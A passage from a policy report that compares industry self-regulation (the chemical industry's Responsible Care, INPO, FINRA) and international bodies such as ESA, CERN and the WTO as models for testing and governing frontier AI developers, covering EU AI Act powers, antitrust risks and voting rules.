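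*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code had nevertheless reduced pollution. This was possible because US factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

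Some of the chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller accidental spill triggers an emergency report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

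Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Measured against similar plants, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the usual variation in a firm's yearly change. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

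The result was less clear when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record. The members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, but this method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore warn against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse. Members might, for example, have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. King and Lenox are more confident that the program did not make members improve faster.

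Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also noted that if companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, members will look bad even if the programme helps them. The data on plants' output were also poor, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of that year's output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Because companies choose whether to join, they looked for reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Complying with Responsible Care then adds less to the company's costs, so it is more likely to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. If the New Jersey pressure has no direct effect on the Louisiana plant, any resulting change in that plant's pollution should be due to the programme.

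Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

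That estimate depends on the assumption about Louisiana. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana as well, the true increase from membership would be larger than 15.9%. If it moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the increase to Responsible Care. The estimated effect was also smaller in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier working paper, which found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The finding that Responsible Care did not cut its members' pollution is therefore much more secure than the finding that it raised their pollution.

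A safety code might attract polluters because it gives them cover, which King and Lenox compare to a smoke screen. When every member can display the same commitment, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, and the careless ones gain more from the confusion. The same could happen if a developer with weak safeguards joined an AI standards body that checked very little.

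Responsible Care may have worked better at preventing accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also studied serious accidents at chemical plants, and their published results were favourable to the programme. That difference would make sense, because an explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while routine pollution mostly harms people outside the plant.

### Outside certification came later

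Andrew King later argued that effective programmes have an outside party that can discipline members and impartial checks on whether members comply. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says his research with Lenox helped to improve Responsible Care. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members needed outside certification.

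Certification does not seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but emissions are easier to measure.

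The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper system for managing safety and the environment. A company can have an excellent system for setting targets and still set low ones. The White House Accord could have the same weakness, since it does not say how safe a model has to be. Certification would probably be more effective if the certifier measured results and bad results had consequences for the company.

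### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers?

| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm loses by refusing | The right to trade for the public | Possibly its insurance | At worst, its membership | Little at present |
| Regulator in reserve | SEC | NRC | Pollution regulators, but none enforced the code | None in the US that can require a test before release |
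| Number of firms | More than 3,000 | 27 | 130–160 members among about 1,500 firms | A handful |
| Technology | Varied services | Two main reactor types | Very varied products | Similar methods that change quickly |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak when INPO began | Strong | Strong |

FINRA disciplines thousands of competing firms, so an industry body can work with a large and varied membership if the law makes expulsion ruinous. INPO has no such law and depends more on the circumstances of its industry. King and Lenox, drawing on a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, mention the small number of companies, the limited competition between them, and the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Utilities knew that if they ignored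 INPO's private criticism, INPO could take it to the more powerful NRC.

AI developers clearly meet the condition on **numbers**, since there are only a few leading American companies. But INPO includes every American nuclear operator, while the planned authority would start without Meta. It would also have no power over Chinese developers, although Elon Musk has called for "three or four" of them to take part in mutual testing, according to Rubio-Licht.

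**Similar technology** helps because members can learn from one another's mistakes. American reactors are of two main types, so a cracked part in one plant is a warning to others with the same design. AI developers also train their models in similar ways, so a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on another's. However, reactors last for decades, so an inspector who returns after two years finds the same machine, while an AI developer may have replaced its main model several times by then. An INPO for AI would therefore need inspectors who are present nearly all the time, as METR's team at Anthropic is meant to be.

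The main argument for expecting an industry to police itself is often that its members share a reputation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO, the nuclear power industry's own inspection body, as a model for offshore drilling, where one accident also harms the whole sector. But the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, wanted a body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The chemical industry's record supports his view, because its members had good reason to worry about their shared reputation, yet their code didn't make them cut pollution faster than outsiders.

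Nuclear operators share liability as well as a reputation, because federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the first layer of insurance. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies, so an accident in Pennsylvania brought no new customers to a utility in Illinois, and an operator could share its safety methods without helping a rival. AI developers are more like chemical companies in this respect. One company's accident can reduce public trust in its competitors, but they may also win its customers.

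The largest difference from nuclear power, at least in the United States, is that AI has no **regulator backing up the industry body**. If an AI standards body found that a member was hiding a dangerous fault, it could tell CAISI, the press or the company's customers, but none of them could order the model off the market as the NRC can shut a plant. The EU's AI Office comes closer because it has legal powers over developers.

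AI also lacks public records like those that exposed the failure of Responsible Care. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without a similar record of incidents at AI companies, including those that refuse to join a standards body, it would be hard to tell whether the body was reducing incidents.

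## How does a firm's consent differ from a government's?

The nuclear industry's inspectors could rely on a regulator that could close a plant, but governments have no such regulator above them. If Southland, in the invented body, refuses to let the other members test a model its army uses, they can complain but normally can't order it to comply. If Cedar refuses, Northland's parliament can pass a law requiring it to open its model to testing, as long as Cedar does business in Northland.

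| | A government | A firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who can consent, and for how long? | Ministers sign, but parliament may have to ratify and usually votes the money every year. A treaty outlasts the ministers who signed it. | The chief executive or the board. A contract lasts for its term and may not follow the business to a new owner. |
| To whom does it answer? | Parliament, courts and voters | Directors, and through them shareholders |
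| What does sharing put at risk? | Security secrets and public money | Trade secrets, release plans and sales |
| How easily can it leave? | On the treaty's terms, sometimes only after years | On the contract's terms, or by leaving a market |
| Who can override its refusal? | Normally nobody, though EU members are a partial exception | Any state with power over its business |

### Why a minister's signature may not be enough

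When a government signs a major treaty, it usually shows only that it intends to join. The treaty binds the state once it ratifies, which often requires a vote in parliament. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve. The American government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, so the United States never became a party.

A president can make many international agreements without the Senate's approval, but a successor can leave them just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A shared compute body that needs ten years of payments would be unwise to rely on a president's consent alone.

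Ratification doesn't guarantee the money either. ITER's founding agreement took effect in October 2007. That December, Congress gave the American part of the project about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested. The United States remained a member and still owed its share, but the American project team had to stop much of its work.

The 2026 regulation on gigafactories contains one way around yearly budgets. Countries that wanted to use pandemic recovery money had to transfer it to EuroHPC fully and irrevocably, according to the Council of the EU. A new government that changes its mind about AI therefore can't take the money back. If a country's site loses the competition, EuroHPC keeps managing the money and spends it on that site or on another AI or quantum investment the country has named.

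### Who speaks for a company?

A chief executive can sign a testing agreement in an afternoon, but the board would normally have to approve a promise that could delay the company's main product. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the public doesn't elect them, even if it bears most of the harm from a dangerous model.

Directors can usually agree to expensive tests. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts rarely overturn a decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Shareholders can also sue directors for checking too little. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, a shareholder sued the directors for having no system to oversee food safety, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019. An AI company's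 board that ignored repeated warnings about its models might face a similar claim.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The directors therefore have more freedom to accept a costly test, but outsiders have little power to demand one, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

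The White House Accord calls for each signatory to have an independent board committee receive its auditors' reports. The National Law Review points out that this brings safety problems to directors who supervise management, not just to technical staff. But the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, so the directors could still decide to release the model.

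Governments often influence one another's votes, but they don't own shares in one another, as some firms do. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, and both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Google has a stake in Anthropic, and both are founders of the planned standards authority. A body that gave each of these firms a vote might overestimate how many independent opinions it was getting.

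A firm can also change owners. If someone buys all its shares, its contracts normally continue, although the new owner may interpret them less generously. If a buyer takes only the models and the staff, the promise to submit to tests may stay with the old company, which no longer has the models. A body can reduce this risk by requiring a firm to pass its duties on to any buyer of the model. It has less protection against bankruptcy, because American law lets a bankrupt company abandon many contracts it hasn't finished performing.

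### What each fears losing

A trade secret is valuable, confidential information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Suppose Birch gives testers a description of its training method and the description reaches Cedar. Birch may win damages, but it can't make Cedar's engineers forget what they read. Birch therefore has good reason to ask who will see its records, even if it has nothing to hide about safety.

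Governments worry more about security. A test might show that a model can break into Northland's electricity grid, and Northland may not want four other members to know how. Many international agreements have exceptions for such cases. Under the main EU treaty, a member state can withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. World trade law has a similar exception. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could review Russia's use of that exception, but it gave Russia a lot of room to define its own security interests and accepted Russia's defence.

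Firms have no equally broad exception. A regulator that demands a trade secret will usually have to keep it confidential, but the firm can't refuse just because it considers the information sensitive. In a body with both governments and firms as members, Southland could cite national security and withhold a model entirely, while Birch would have to hand over a similar model under a promise of confidentiality.

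### Leaving, or refusing to obey

International law generally treats states as equals with no government above them, so a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Some old customs, such as the protection of diplomats, bind even states that never signed a treaty, but no customary rule requires a government to share computing power or submit its AI models to tests. The United Nations Security Council can also impose duties on countries that voted against them or had no vote, but those countries accepted its authority when they joined the UN.

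A treaty can be slow for a state to leave. ITER's members couldn't withdraw in the first ten years, and the host can't use the withdrawal clause at all. A member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs. EuroHPC is much easier to leave, with six months' notice. A firm's exit likewise depends on its contract, but if it leaves early, the other parties can often win damages in court.

EU countries have gone further than most by accepting in advance that a majority may outvote them on many subjects and that a common court may rule against them. In June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for not obeying an earlier judgment on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, and the European Commission deducted the money from its EU funds.

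The Commission's deductions from Hungary's EU funds penalized a sovereign government, but they still rested on consent. Hungary agreed to the system when it joined the EU and could escape it by leaving. The method also worked only because Hungary received EU funds, so an AI testing body that pays its members nothing can't copy it.

### When a state turns consent into a duty

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The developer must provide access through its programming interface or other technical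 means, including source code if the Commission requests it.

A developer that refuses to give the European Commission access to its model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The developer can challenge the Commission in court, but it can't stop the Commission simply by refusing consent.

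The power is narrower than compulsory testing of every model before release. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, and the Act doesn't generally cover research on a model before it reaches the EU market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act excludes AI used only for military or national-security purposes, so governments have exempted some of their own systems. A firm can also keep a model out of the EU, though it would give up a very large market.

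Illinois, by contrast, will require outside audits, though the first are not due until 2028. An audit requirement forces a firm to admit an auditor even if it would rather not. But the firm often chooses and pays the auditor, and a bad report stops a release only if the law gives it that effect. The Illinois requirement may also not last in its present form. Congress can override state law, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

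A government can also revoke a legal duty as easily as a firm can stop cooperating voluntarily. When *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out how AI rules might develop, a presidential order required American developers to notify their government of very large training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Belfield's own proposal relies on chips more than fines. Governments would let a developer collect a large number of advanced chips only if it accepted oversight, and a country could import them only if it regulated its developers to an agreed standard. A country could still refuse, but it would lose access to the chips. This could put much more pressure on an unwilling government than a resolution could, but only if the few countries that control the chip supply agree among themselves. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will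 keep depending on large amounts of computing power, and says the plan would make much less sense if it did not.

Some developers want testing to be mandatory for their rivals as well as themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A developer that spends two weeks on tests while others skip them may lose customers. If everyone must run them, that developer gets the safety benefit without falling behind. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. That motive is also possible. The details of the tests and their cost to a small firm would help show which explanation is right.

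### An agreement that governments can make and rivals may not

According to the law and security site Lawfare, Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This resembles a minimum participation clause in a treaty. Governments can agree to such a clause, but rival companies that do so may break competition law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did any good. These include price-fixing and "naked" limits on output, where competitors simply agree to supply less.

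| What rival developers do | Likely treatment | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test models together and report flaws | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Exchanging prices, release dates or training plans |
| Write a safety standard | Rule of reason | Letting competitors rig the process |
| Exclude a rival | Usually rule of reason | Controlling something that the rival needs in order to compete |
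| Agree to slow development | Possibly illegal per se | Limiting output without any joint project that requires the limit |

Joint testing is easiest to defend when the firms exchange only technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share antitrust enforcement, announced that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents this as a useful model for reports of AI weaknesses, misuse and incidents. It doesn't settle whether firms may discuss how fast to train their next models.

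Joint standards can protect the public, but competitors can use them against each other. In 1980, a US fire-safety association voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers could face antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely turned the association's code into law. The planned AI authority could face a similar problem if its founders wrote a test that their own models passed easily and an open-weight rival's could not.

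Excluding a rival is often lawful. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of an office-supply shop as illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. An AI body that expels Birch for refusing a test is therefore on firmer legal ground if Birch can still sell its model. If every large customer buys only certified models, expulsion would hurt Birch more and give the body more influence, but a lawsuit would also be more dangerous for the body.

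**An agreement to slow development** carries the most legal risk. A court could treat it as a limit on output, and a good motive might not help, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they feared low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a defense for restricting competition. Holland & Knight suggest that courts would see joint investment in safety research very differently, as long as each firm kept control of its own timetable.

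Some agreements to delay a model might still be legal despite the engineers' case. Firms might argue that a short pause was necessary for a real joint test. That argument is stronger for a two-week delay of one model than for a general promise to progress more slowly.

### Less protection than a safe harbour

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984, which Congress later widened, protects some joint research, production and standard-setting. Courts must judge covered activities under the rule of reason. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, but they can recover only their actual losses if the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days. On a loss of $100 million, notification would save the participants $200 million.

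Joint model testing has a good chance of qualifying, because the Act covers experiments and the testing of prototypes. But the Act excludes many agreements that restrict what participants sell or what other research they do, so it probably wouldn't protect a general slowdown. For standards, the limit on damages protects the organisation that writes them but not the competing firms that take part. To qualify, that organisation must be open and balanced, with fair procedures and a right of appeal. The planned AI authority might not qualify if it let only its three founders write the rules. Holland & Knight call the protection "partial", which seems right.

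In December 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors because they considered them outdated, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. On 23 February 2026, they asked for views on a replacement (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The following month, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that businesses needed "clear, stable guidance" (Eichelberger, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*, 2026).

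On 12 September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, stressed that he was giving his personal opinion and said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Google and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

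The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of its antitrust division, said the government was considering an update to the 2014 cyber guidance and that he would meet any leading developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked to meet. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Both accounts could be true if the companies spoke to other officials or approached the department later.

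Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

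A friendly letter would not stop a private lawsuit. On 18 September, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged agreement to slow development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to show that the four companies made an agreement, and their evidence includes public statements by executives who supported Amodei's essay. Publicly supporting an idea is not the same as making a deal, so the claim may fail. But a lawyer who reads it might advise a firm to say less to its competitors.

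Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of liability discourages this kind of cooperation. Some firms evidently cooperate anyway. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But all three had a commercial reason to share that information, so the example doesn't show how freely they would share embarrassing faults in their own models.

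Developers could avoid much of the problem more simply by asking Congress for a rule. American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a rule that would reduce competition. If Congress required every developer to complete a two-week test before release, the firms wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

### A veto, a seat or a contract?

In a mixed body, governments and firms could have equal votes, as they do in the invented one. A firm's best argument for a veto is that the body could otherwise take something the firm can never get back. If the other four members voted to copy Birch's trained parameters to a shared cluster, one careless engineer could destroy much of the company's value. Without protection from such a vote, Birch might not join, leaving the body with no model to test.

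But a general veto would also let Birch block a harder test of its own model, or the funding for it. Voters can remove Northland's government for doing this, but not Birch's directors. A veto limited to how Birch's secrets are handled would address its strongest concern without letting it choose the test.

The EU has tried splitting the decisions in this way. In ECSEL, an electronics research partnership that ran from 2014 to 2021, industry associations held a third of the votes on the main board, the Commission held a third, and the participating countries together held a third. When the board couldn't reach consensus, it needed 75% of the votes, so industry as a whole could block a decision. But a separate board of public authorities chose which projects received public money, so companies couldn't veto grants to their competitors.

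A firm with only a **seat** can warn the governments that a proposed test won't work, but it can't stop them from using it. EuroHPC gives its industry associations this role. The role suits an evaluation body, which needs to know how developers build their models and must be able to publish results they dislike. But a firm that attends every meeting may learn about a rival's weaknesses, and officials who depend on its engineers may adopt its view even though it has no vote. The body can ask firms to leave the room when it discusses a competitor's model, and it can give seats to small developers and independent researchers.

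A **contract** works best when the body needs something specific, such as 10,000 chips or 20 days with a model. It can set a price, a deadline and a penalty, and a court can enforce these more easily against a company than against a sovereign state. The EU's gigafactory consortia will work under hosting agreements of this kind. But nobody can list every necessary test in advance. If a new danger appears in the third year of a five-year contract, the firm may demand a high price to change the terms, or wait for the contract to end.

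For most evaluation bodies, the best arrangement is probably to give a firm an advisory seat, a contract for access, and a veto only over the use of its own secrets. The case for giving a firm more power is stronger in a compute body, where it may be providing most of the money. An investor that supplies two thirds of the capital can reasonably ask for a say in any change that would make its investment worthless.

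A firm with no vote can still have more practical power over a shared body than a member government has, because it can refuse to supply something the body can't quickly replace. Suppose Southland withdraws the €20 million a year it gives the invented body. The other four members can replace it by paying €5 million more each. Now suppose Cedar, which has no vote, makes the only chips that can run the body's tests. If Cedar declines to renew its supply contract and another supplier would need two years to replace it, the body can't test new models in the meantime, however its members vote.

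A testing body can usually carry on if a small state refuses to join, but it may have little left to run or test if a leading chip designer or AI developer refuses. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods covered by the main nuclear export-control group has between six and 59 manufacturers.

But even a powerful firm has a home government that can give it orders. The United States decides which countries may buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, whatever Nvidia prefers. The Netherlands has unusual influence for a country of 18 million people because it controls exports by ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Southland has no such power over Cedar if Cedar's factories, staff and bank accounts are all abroad. Southland may have to offer Cedar good terms, or persuade the government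 that can give Cedar orders.

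## How can a body decide or expand when some members refuse?

A body's founders can design it so that a member's refusal doesn't stop it from acting. They can let the willing members act without the others, require fewer votes for routine decisions, or count silence as agreement. They can also fix the conditions for joining in advance, give large contributors more votes, or let an unhappy member leave. Each of these arrangements has a drawback, and some only move the veto elsewhere.

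The European Space Agency (ESA) and the particle physics laboratory CERN combine most of these devices. Both have grown for decades, even though each can admit a new member only if every existing member agrees.

### Paying only for the programmes a member wants

ESA's founding treaty, the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975), divides the agency's work into mandatory activities and optional programmes. All members pay for the mandatory activities, which include a scientific programme, roughly in proportion to their national incomes. A member can stay out of any optional programme, such as one for a new rocket.

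An optional programme begins when a majority of all members vote to accept it as an ESA activity. This takes 12 votes with 23 members, and a country can vote yes without intending to pay. Any member that doesn't want to take part then has three months to say so formally. The remaining countries write a declaration that sets out the programme's phases, its budget and each country's share. A country that can't accept those terms by the deadline drops out. After that, only the participants vote on matters that concern the programme alone, and they adopt its yearly budget by a two-thirds majority.

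A country that stays out of a programme gives up its vote on it and its right to buy what the programme develops, but it doesn't stop the others. Two thirds of the participants must approve a new phase, and those countries must supply at least two thirds of the money. If eight countries take part and one that pays 40% of the cost refuses, the other seven supply only 60%, so they can't approve the next phase. But the convention lets them make their own arrangements to continue without the large contributor's money.

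Opt-in programmes take a lot of bargaining, because each one has to recruit its own funders. Governments are more willing to pay if their own companies get some of the work. The convention therefore requires ESA to share out contracts fairly, taking into account what each country contributes. This brings in money, but ESA may have to pass over the cheapest supplier.

ESA's members can't opt out of its mandatory activities, but they must all agree on the level of funding for those activities over the next five years, so the least generous government can hold it down. In 2019 ESA announced that its mandatory science programme would get its first significant increase in 25 years. The unanimity rule probably contributed to the wait, though governments may also have preferred optional programmes that brought contracts to their own companies.

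### How CERN approved a second laboratory

CERN's members also choose which programmes to join, but CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) makes it harder to start a programme than it is at ESA.

| Decision | ESA | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a new member | All members | All members |
| Start an optional or additional programme | A majority of all members | Two thirds of all members |
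| Adopt a programme's budget | Two thirds of the participants | Two thirds of the participants that vote |
| Appoint a director-general | Two thirds of all members | Two thirds of all members |
| Expel a member that breaks its obligations | Two thirds of all members | Two thirds of all members |
| Most other business | A majority of those voting | A majority of those voting |
| Amend the convention | All members must accept | All members must accept |

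In the 1960s, CERN's scientists wanted to build a second laboratory with an accelerator about ten times as powerful as their existing one. The original convention provided for only one laboratory, so the members first had to amend it. The council recommended the new text in December 1967, but it took effect only in January 1971, after every member had accepted it in writing.

Britain announced in 1968 that it wouldn't take part, and other members competed to host the new laboratory. In 1970 CERN's designers proposed building the accelerator next to the existing site. This lowered the cost and ended the contest. Britain changed its mind that December, and the council approved the project in February 1971. The accelerator began operating in 1976.

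CERN's rules allowed the other members to proceed without Britain, but they would have had to replace its money. The cheaper design therefore probably did more than the voting rule to rescue the project. The rule still helped, because Britain couldn't demand special terms by threatening to block the project.

CERN's convention also contains a narrow veto that other bodies could copy. By a two-thirds vote, the council can set a minimum period that countries must stay in a programme and a spending limit for that period. It can later change either one only if no participating country votes against the change. A government that joins therefore knows how long it is committed and how much the programme can spend in that time, but it cannot use this veto to block the programme's daily work.

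### Letting new members in

ESA's convention took effect in 1980, once all ten founding countries named in it had ratified it. France ratified last, more than five years after the signing. ESA grew to 23 members when Slovenia joined in January 2025.

Slovenia became an associate member of ESA in 2016 and published the convention in its official gazette, Uradni list (2024), as part of its ratification. Associate membership lets a country work with ESA for years before the members decide whether to admit it fully. A later veto is then less likely, because the existing members know the applicant and can settle their objections beforehand. But this route is slow, and ESA needs a unanimous vote even to begin this kind of cooperation.

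ESA and CERN also give existing members a financial reason to admit new ones. A newcomer makes a special payment towards what the others have already built, which normally reduces the existing members' contributions. Suppose the cluster in the invented five-member body is worth €300 million. If a sixth member pays €50 million for an equal share, each of the other five saves €10 million. A member that vetoes the newcomer gives up that saving.

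A body can avoid individual votes on admission by **fixing the criteria in advance**. At CERN, for example, countries that had helped to plan the laboratory could join by ratifying the convention, without anyone's approval. All other countries needed a unanimous vote. Fixed criteria protect an applicant from a member that wants a favour in return for its vote. But the founders may write criteria that suit their friends, and someone still has to judge whether an applicant meets them. The members may also have to accept a country that meets every criterion but that they have come to distrust.

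The World Trade Organization has a compromise between fixed criteria and a veto. According to Forethought's overview of international organisations, two thirds of its members can admit a newcomer, but any member can decline to extend its own obligations to that newcomer. This would be harder to arrange in a shared compute body, where all the members rely on the same machine and staff.

### When silence counts as agreement

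Many bodies set a deadline for objections and treat silence as consent. If a single objection can still block the proposal, the deadline only shortens the wait for members to decide. Under ESA's three-month rule, a member that objects is left out of the programme but does not block it for the others.

Governments adopted a stronger version for safety at sea. Amendments to their 1960 treaty took effect only if two thirds of the parties explicitly accepted them, and several still lacked enough acceptances when governments replaced the treaty in 1974. Under the new treaty, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping. A country that objects isn't bound by the amendment, but it usually can't stop the amendment from binding others.

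A similar rule could help an AI evaluation body update its test methods, which may go out of date within months. It would be less useful for buying chips, because parliaments have to approve the money and can't do that by staying silent. Small governments may also miss a deadline because they don't have the staff to follow the subject.

WTO members automatically adopt a panel's ruling on a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it, and the winning side has no reason to agree. Under the previous system, the losing government could block the ruling by itself.

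WTO members had given up the veto over rulings, but they still needed consensus to appoint the judges who heard appeals. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the appeals body hasn't had enough judges to hear a case. A government that loses can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. One member's veto over appointments can therefore have much the same effect as a veto over rulings.

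### What 40% of the votes can block

Weighted voting gives more votes to members that pay more. Suppose the invented body's members change their contributions so that Northland supplies 40% of the money, Alder 25%, Birch 15%, and Cedar and Southland 10% each. Each member's share of the votes equals its share of the money, and a proposal needs two thirds of the votes to pass.

| Who votes against | Votes in favour | Does the proposal pass? |
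|---|---|---|
| Northland | 60 | No |
| Alder | 75 | Yes |
| Alder and Cedar | 65 | No |
| Birch and Cedar | 75 | Yes |
| Birch, Cedar and Southland | 65 | No |

Northland can block any proposal alone. Alder needs the support of any one other member to do so. Without Northland or Alder, Birch, Cedar and Southland can block a proposal only if all three act together. Weighted voting has left only Northland with the veto that all five members had under unanimity.

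Birch pays 50% more than Cedar but gets no more power, because Cedar's 10 votes would change the result in every case where Birch's 15 do. Members should therefore work out which groups can pass or block a proposal before they agree to pay for extra votes.

A member can block a proposal alone if the other members' votes fall short of the threshold. With a two-thirds threshold, that takes more than a third of the vote. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% for its most important decisions, so a veto takes just over 15%. The United States has about 16.5% and is the only country that can veto alone. Forethought reports that the 85% rule is currently blocking changes that would give China more votes and the United States fewer. Voting weights that matched the members' importance when they founded a body can thus become outdated, and the members they favour can refuse to update them.

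Admitting a new member also changes who has a veto. If a sixth member joins the invented body and adds 20 to the existing 100, Northland's share falls from 40% to a third. The others then have exactly two thirds, enough to pass a proposal without it. Northland might oppose the newcomer to keep its veto, even though the extra money would improve the cluster.

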